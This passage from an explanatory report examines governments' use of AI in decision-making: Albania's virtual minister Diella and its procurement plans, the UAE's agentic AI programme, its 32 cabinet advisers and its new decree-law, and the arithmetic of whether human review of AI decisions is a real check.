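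No government is known to have used a system of this kind to set a real tax rate or benefit. The closest attempt at live policy is probably a later AI Economist study, which Tacchetti and colleagues describe, on how strict pandemic lockdowns should be. The study used a simulation to predict that its proposed policy would limit deaths without too many job losses.

The researchers advise against using their systems to govern. Zheng, Trott and colleagues wrote in *The AI Economist* (2021) that their results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and want elected representatives to remain responsible for putting policies into practice. In their 2025 review, Tacchetti and colleagues still described the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage.

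## AI in the cabinet: Albania and the United Arab Emirates

Outside simulations and games, two governments have announced roles for AI at the top of the state. Albania named a program called Diella a minister in September 2025 and promised an end to corruption in public contracts. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that AI agents, programs that carry out steps towards a goal by themselves, would do half of the federal government's work within two years. Both governments have since said that people will still make the important decisions.

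### From website assistant to minister

Diella began in 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Semini (2025), in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, reported that the government had developed it with Microsoft and that it had helped users with about 1 million enquiries and documents. This figure doesn't show whether users got their documents any faster.

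On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet. A week later, an avatar in traditional dress gave a three-minute speech to parliament from two large screens. According to the script, the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", and Diella was there to help people, not replace them. Opposition members believed the government would use Diella to hide corruption, but did not explain how. They banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes.

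They also boycotted the vote that followed, in which 82 of the 140 members approved the whole cabinet's programme. The president's decree had put Rama in charge of creating and running the virtual minister, so the minister's powers seem to belong to him. No known law lets the software sign a contract.

A lawsuit has raised the question of who is legally responsible for Diella. The avatar has the face and voice of an actor, Anila Bisha, who learned of the appointment while watching the presentation of the cabinet. Bisha says her December 2024 contract covered only the website assistant, and only for a year (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). She is seeking €1 million in damages from the Council of Ministers, Rama, the state agency that runs e-Albania and a private company that helped produce the avatar. The government says her claim has no basis. A firm that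 lost a contract because of Diella would presumably also have to sue people and institutions rather than Diella itself.

In December 2025 a special court ordered house arrest and other measures against senior officials of the state agency AKSHI during an investigation into alleged corruption, which reportedly concerns contracts for digital services. According to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, a summary of a September 2026 report by a network of investigative journalists, prosecutors are also looking into rigged tenders, bribes and cooperation with a criminal group. The allegations concern the agency's staff, not Diella's software.

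### Has Diella awarded a contract?

Rama promised in 2025 that "public tenders will be 100% incorruptible", but Diella has almost certainly not awarded any. In February 2026 Shehu described it as still a chatbot. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert she interviewed, knew of no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, later said the government aimed to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year, probably 2027, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a press release from the government's Media and Information Agency. This target would make little sense if Diella were already choosing suppliers.

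On 17 November 2026 Rama announced that the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, which contains his speech, states that technology will support every step but that decisions will remain human. A week earlier he had told a forum in Paris that Albania was aiming for procurement entirely through AI, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. The two statements are compatible only if "entirely" means that AI takes part in every step but does not make the final decisions.

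Under the new plan, a central body will buy on behalf of the ministries. Diella will use more than 40 public registers to compile a file on each business, so firms will no longer have to collect certificates before they bid. Rama also wants Diella to oversee the technical specifications, the maximum price and the evaluation of bids. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella.

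### What a program could do about bribery

Some of this could reduce corruption. An official who issues certificates can hold one back until a firm pays a bribe, and an automatic check of the registers removes that opportunity. A program can also apply the same criteria to every bid and record how it scored each one. Firms should save time as well.

But people can rig a tender before anyone submits a bid. Suppose a hospital needs ten ambulances, and the official who writes the specification wants a friend's company to win. The official requires a loading area exactly 3.42 metres long, which only that company's model has. A program that scores the bids correctly will choose the friend's company, and an auditor who checks the scoring will find nothing wrong.

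Diella's planned work on specifications could therefore matter more than its work on bids, if it can spot requirements that only one product meets. But people will still decide what to buy, and they will maintain the software and its data. Someone could bribe them instead of the official who evaluates bids, so the AKSHI investigation matters even if nobody tampered with Diella. Mark Marku, a media scholar quoted by Shehu, says the allegations damage Diella's credibility in any case.

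A program also cannot pursue "incorruptible" as an objective, because nobody records successful bribes. The closest proxy is probably competition between firms. Rama said that 23 per cent of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid in 2025, compared with 32.3 per cent in the European Union. He also said that procedures without open competition had fallen from 31 per cent of the total in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in 2025. If these figures are right, Albania made most of this progress without an AI minister. Such figures would make poor targets by themselves, because the ambulance seller could ask another company to submit a bid that was sure to lose.

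It will be hard to tell whether the new system works, because the government is also centralising its purchasing, changing the procurement law and getting help from the United Nations' procurement experts at about the same time. The government could draw lots to decide which ministries get Diella's tools first, then compare prices and audit findings, but it has not announced a test of this kind.

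### The UAE's plan for half of the government

The UAE's plan is much broader. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that half of the federal government's sectors and services would move to AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making", and that AI would "even evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time". Taken literally, this would be close to optimisation-based governance across half of a national government.

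The plan doesn't specify which outcomes the AI should improve. The 50 per cent target measures how much AI the government uses, and a government could meet it without making anyone's life better. Progress towards the target also depends heavily on how officials count. Suppose a ministry runs ten services, and five of them together receive 2 per cent of all applications. If officials count services rather than applications, automating those five gets the ministry to 50 per cent. Automating only its busiest service gets it to 10 per cent, although far more people would notice. The government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt AI, which gives them a reason to start with whatever is easiest to count.

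The UAE government promised to assess the plan's effects continuously. A more detailed framework followed in May 2026. According to 24.ae's *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات* (2026), it includes indicators for measuring results and training for 80,000 employees. The government may therefore measure more than adoption, but no evaluation of its AI agents is publicly known.

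By August, officials had adopted the principle "human leads, AI enables", according to Noqta's *UAE Starts the Clock on Agentic Government* (2026), a technology company's summary of official news. This is more cautious than the language used in May, when the Government of Dubai's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) described systems "making decisions independently". Officials were also preparing a way to classify which tasks an agent may carry out, and that classification will matter more than the principle.

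Progress has been slower than the announcements might suggest. In June the government gave federal bodies 90 days to choose a service, redesign it around AI agents and launch it, so the first launches were due in mid-September. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reported that a ministerial council reviewed the first phase on 9 September. That phase had focused on training staff and on listing and ranking services. Ministries had proposed projects for the next phase, but the article named none of them.

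In November the cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies can build and run their agents. It also reviewed plans for Mira, a personal assistant that all users of government services should be able to try from March 2027. An assistant that helps people find and complete forms is useful, but it is much closer to Diella's original job than to autonomous government.

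The clearest example of real delegation is in Dubai, where Noqta reports that the municipality is building an agent that will read the drawings for a villa, check them against the building code and issue the permit in minutes instead of days. Permits are good candidates for delegation because the code determines most of the decision and an inspector can check it afterwards.

### Thirty-two advisers

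On 2 September 2026 the UAE cabinet launched a system of 32 AI advisers for its own work. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each item before the cabinet, compare it with practice in other countries and, unlike Cybersyn, recommend what to do. They will also follow up on ministers' decisions.

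Two weeks later Abu Dhabi, one of the country's seven emirates, used an AI agent platform in an executive council meeting for the first time. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reports that AI tools shaped the discussion of public programmes.

Speed is a large part of the case for such advisers. Sami Abdelnour, an AI expert, told 24.ae that a proposal usually passes from one team to the next, while AI can analyse its different effects at the same time. The advisers may also identify effects that a single ministry would overlook. In another Al Bayan article (2026), the Emirati expert Yasser Al Shehhi gives the example of a transport policy that affects the economy, the environment and infrastructure. Such analysis might have helped Boston's school district, whose plan for new school hours left out parents' childcare costs.

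The advisers work only from sources that the government has approved, so whoever approves the sources can influence the advice. If all 32 advisers run on the same model and read the same documents, their opinions are not independent, and they may all make the same mistake. The government has not published these details.

The UAE government has also not said how the advisers weigh one kind of effect against another. Suppose a new road saves drivers time worth 100 million dirhams a year, but its noise and pollution cost residents 60 million. The road looks worthwhile if both groups count equally, but not if the government gives the residents' losses twice the weight. A recommendation to build it would therefore contain a political judgement, and ministers would need to see that judgement to disagree with it.

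The government has not announced an evaluation of the advisers, though it could run one cheaply. For each proposal, officials could record cost forecasts from the advisers and from the ministry's own staff, then check a year later which was more accurate. To test whether the advice changes decisions, the government could give it to the cabinet for only a randomly chosen half of routine items, a design similar to the Dane County trial of risk scores.

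### What it means to "issue" a decision

At the same meeting, the cabinet approved what the official English text calls "a system to issue Cabinet decisions", with support from AI agents and the new advisers. A quick reader could take this to mean that software will make the decisions.

The Arabic wording in 24.ae makes this less likely, because it says the cabinet adopted a system for issuing *its* decisions, which means the cabinet still issues them. The government's Arabic term for agentic AI also translates literally as "assistant AI", which sounds much less autonomous than the English. The most plausible reading is that the software will help prepare, circulate and publish decisions for which ministers remain responsible.

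It could still change how the cabinet works. The stated purpose is continuity and speed, and Sheikh Mohammed spoke of advisers that work 24 hours a day and a government whose decisions are "continuous". This suggests ministers may approve more items between meetings, perhaps on a screen and without discussion. The announcement does not state who signs, whether every minister has to agree, or what happens if one objects.

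Abdelnour says that people remain responsible for the final decision. The experts in Al Bayan, who do not write the cabinet's procedures, also expect the system to support ministers without replacing them. One of them, Sultan Al Raeesi, wants clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability.

### A law on AI in federal bodies

In December 2026 the UAE issued a decree-law on the use of AI in federal bodies. *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that these bodies may use AI in making decisions, but AI may not exercise their discretionary powers, and using it does not transfer any legal power to it. Officials must supervise its output in proportion to the risk. If AI played a substantive part in preparing a decision with legal consequences, the people affected must be told, and they keep their existing rights to object and appeal.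 The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) describes the supervision requirement more strictly, as human review of AI-generated decisions.

A discretionary power leaves the official a choice. For example, a law might require a ministry to license any nurse who has a recognised degree and has passed an exam, and allow it to suspend a clinic "in the public interest". Licensing the nurse follows from the facts, but suspending the clinic needs judgement. Under the new law, AI could handle most of the licensing process but could only advise on the suspension.

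This limit is reasonable, but it would not have stopped a scheme like Robodebt, which followed a fixed rule. The duty to inform people might have helped more, because people who know that a program calculated their debt have a better idea of what to challenge. The cabinet still has to write the detailed regulations, and it is unclear whether the law covers the cabinet's own decisions.

The law also narrows the April plan considerably. If AI cannot use discretion, "autonomous decision-making" has to mean routine cases where the rules already determine the answer. Those cases could easily make up half of a government's work, but they would not include choosing its policies.

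### When human approval is a real check

Both governments rely on a person to approve what the AI produces. In the United States, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that cuts to staff and contractors made keeping a human in the loop "untenable". He would instead let agents do the work and then report back, but only on well-protected networks, with continuous monitoring and as few permissions as possible for each agent (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

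Rojas was talking about IT at one department, not about who should receive a benefit. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at the US border agency, took the opposite view at the same event. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun and said whoever does so is still responsible for the consequences.

Officials from several countries are working on the same problem at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes systems in which a person sets the goal and the limits but does not direct each step. The group's members, who speak for themselves, not the OECD, think such systems could be valuable to the public but are developing faster than the rules needed to keep them safe.

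Rojas's point about resources is partly arithmetic. Suppose an agent makes 4,000 decisions a day, 2 per cent of them wrong, and ten officials have seven hours each to check them. The officials can spend about a minute on every decision or 20 minutes on each of 210 chosen at random. The table assumes that a rushed official notices one mistake in ten and a careful one nine in ten.

| | A minute on every decision | Twenty minutes on a sample |
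|---|---|---|
| Decisions checked | 4,000 | 210 |
| Mistakes among them | 80 | about 4 |
| Mistakes found | 8 | about 4 |
| Mistakes found if the error rate rises to 10% | 40 | about 19 |

Neither method protects most of the people affected. Checking every decision finds a few more mistakes, but it can mislead the agency about how many there are. The officials would approve 99.8 per cent of decisions, which might suggest that the agent is excellent, although 72 of the approved decisions would be wrong. Careful checks of the sample would find mistakes in nearly 2 per cent of cases, which is close to the true rate, and would show clearly if the agent suddenly got worse.

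Rojas's approach is therefore defensible for work that an agency can quickly undo, provided that the agency checks a sample properly and people can appeal. It is a bad way to award a large contract, such as one for a road, because the supplier may have built half of it before an auditor finds the mistake. A ministry awards few contracts of that size, so someone can examine each one before signing.

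As the Swiss refugee trial showed, a high approval rate does not mean that the advice is good. An agency can test how well its officials check decisions by adding some it knows are wrong to the queue and counting how many the officials stop. If they stop only 5 out of 100, their approval adds very little protection, even if the law requires oversight.

Ministers could face the same difficulty. If 32 advisers each write one page on each of 30 agenda items, the cabinet receives 960 pages. Ministers will probably read a summary, which the same system may have written. To disagree with it, they would need staff who can examine the proposal independently, and enough time to hear from them.

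They would also need to be able to refuse without suffering for it. A UAE minister who often sends AI proposals back for more work may look slow to adopt the technology, and the government has said it will judge ministers on how quickly they adopt it. The government could reduce this pressure by also crediting ministers for the mistakes they catch.
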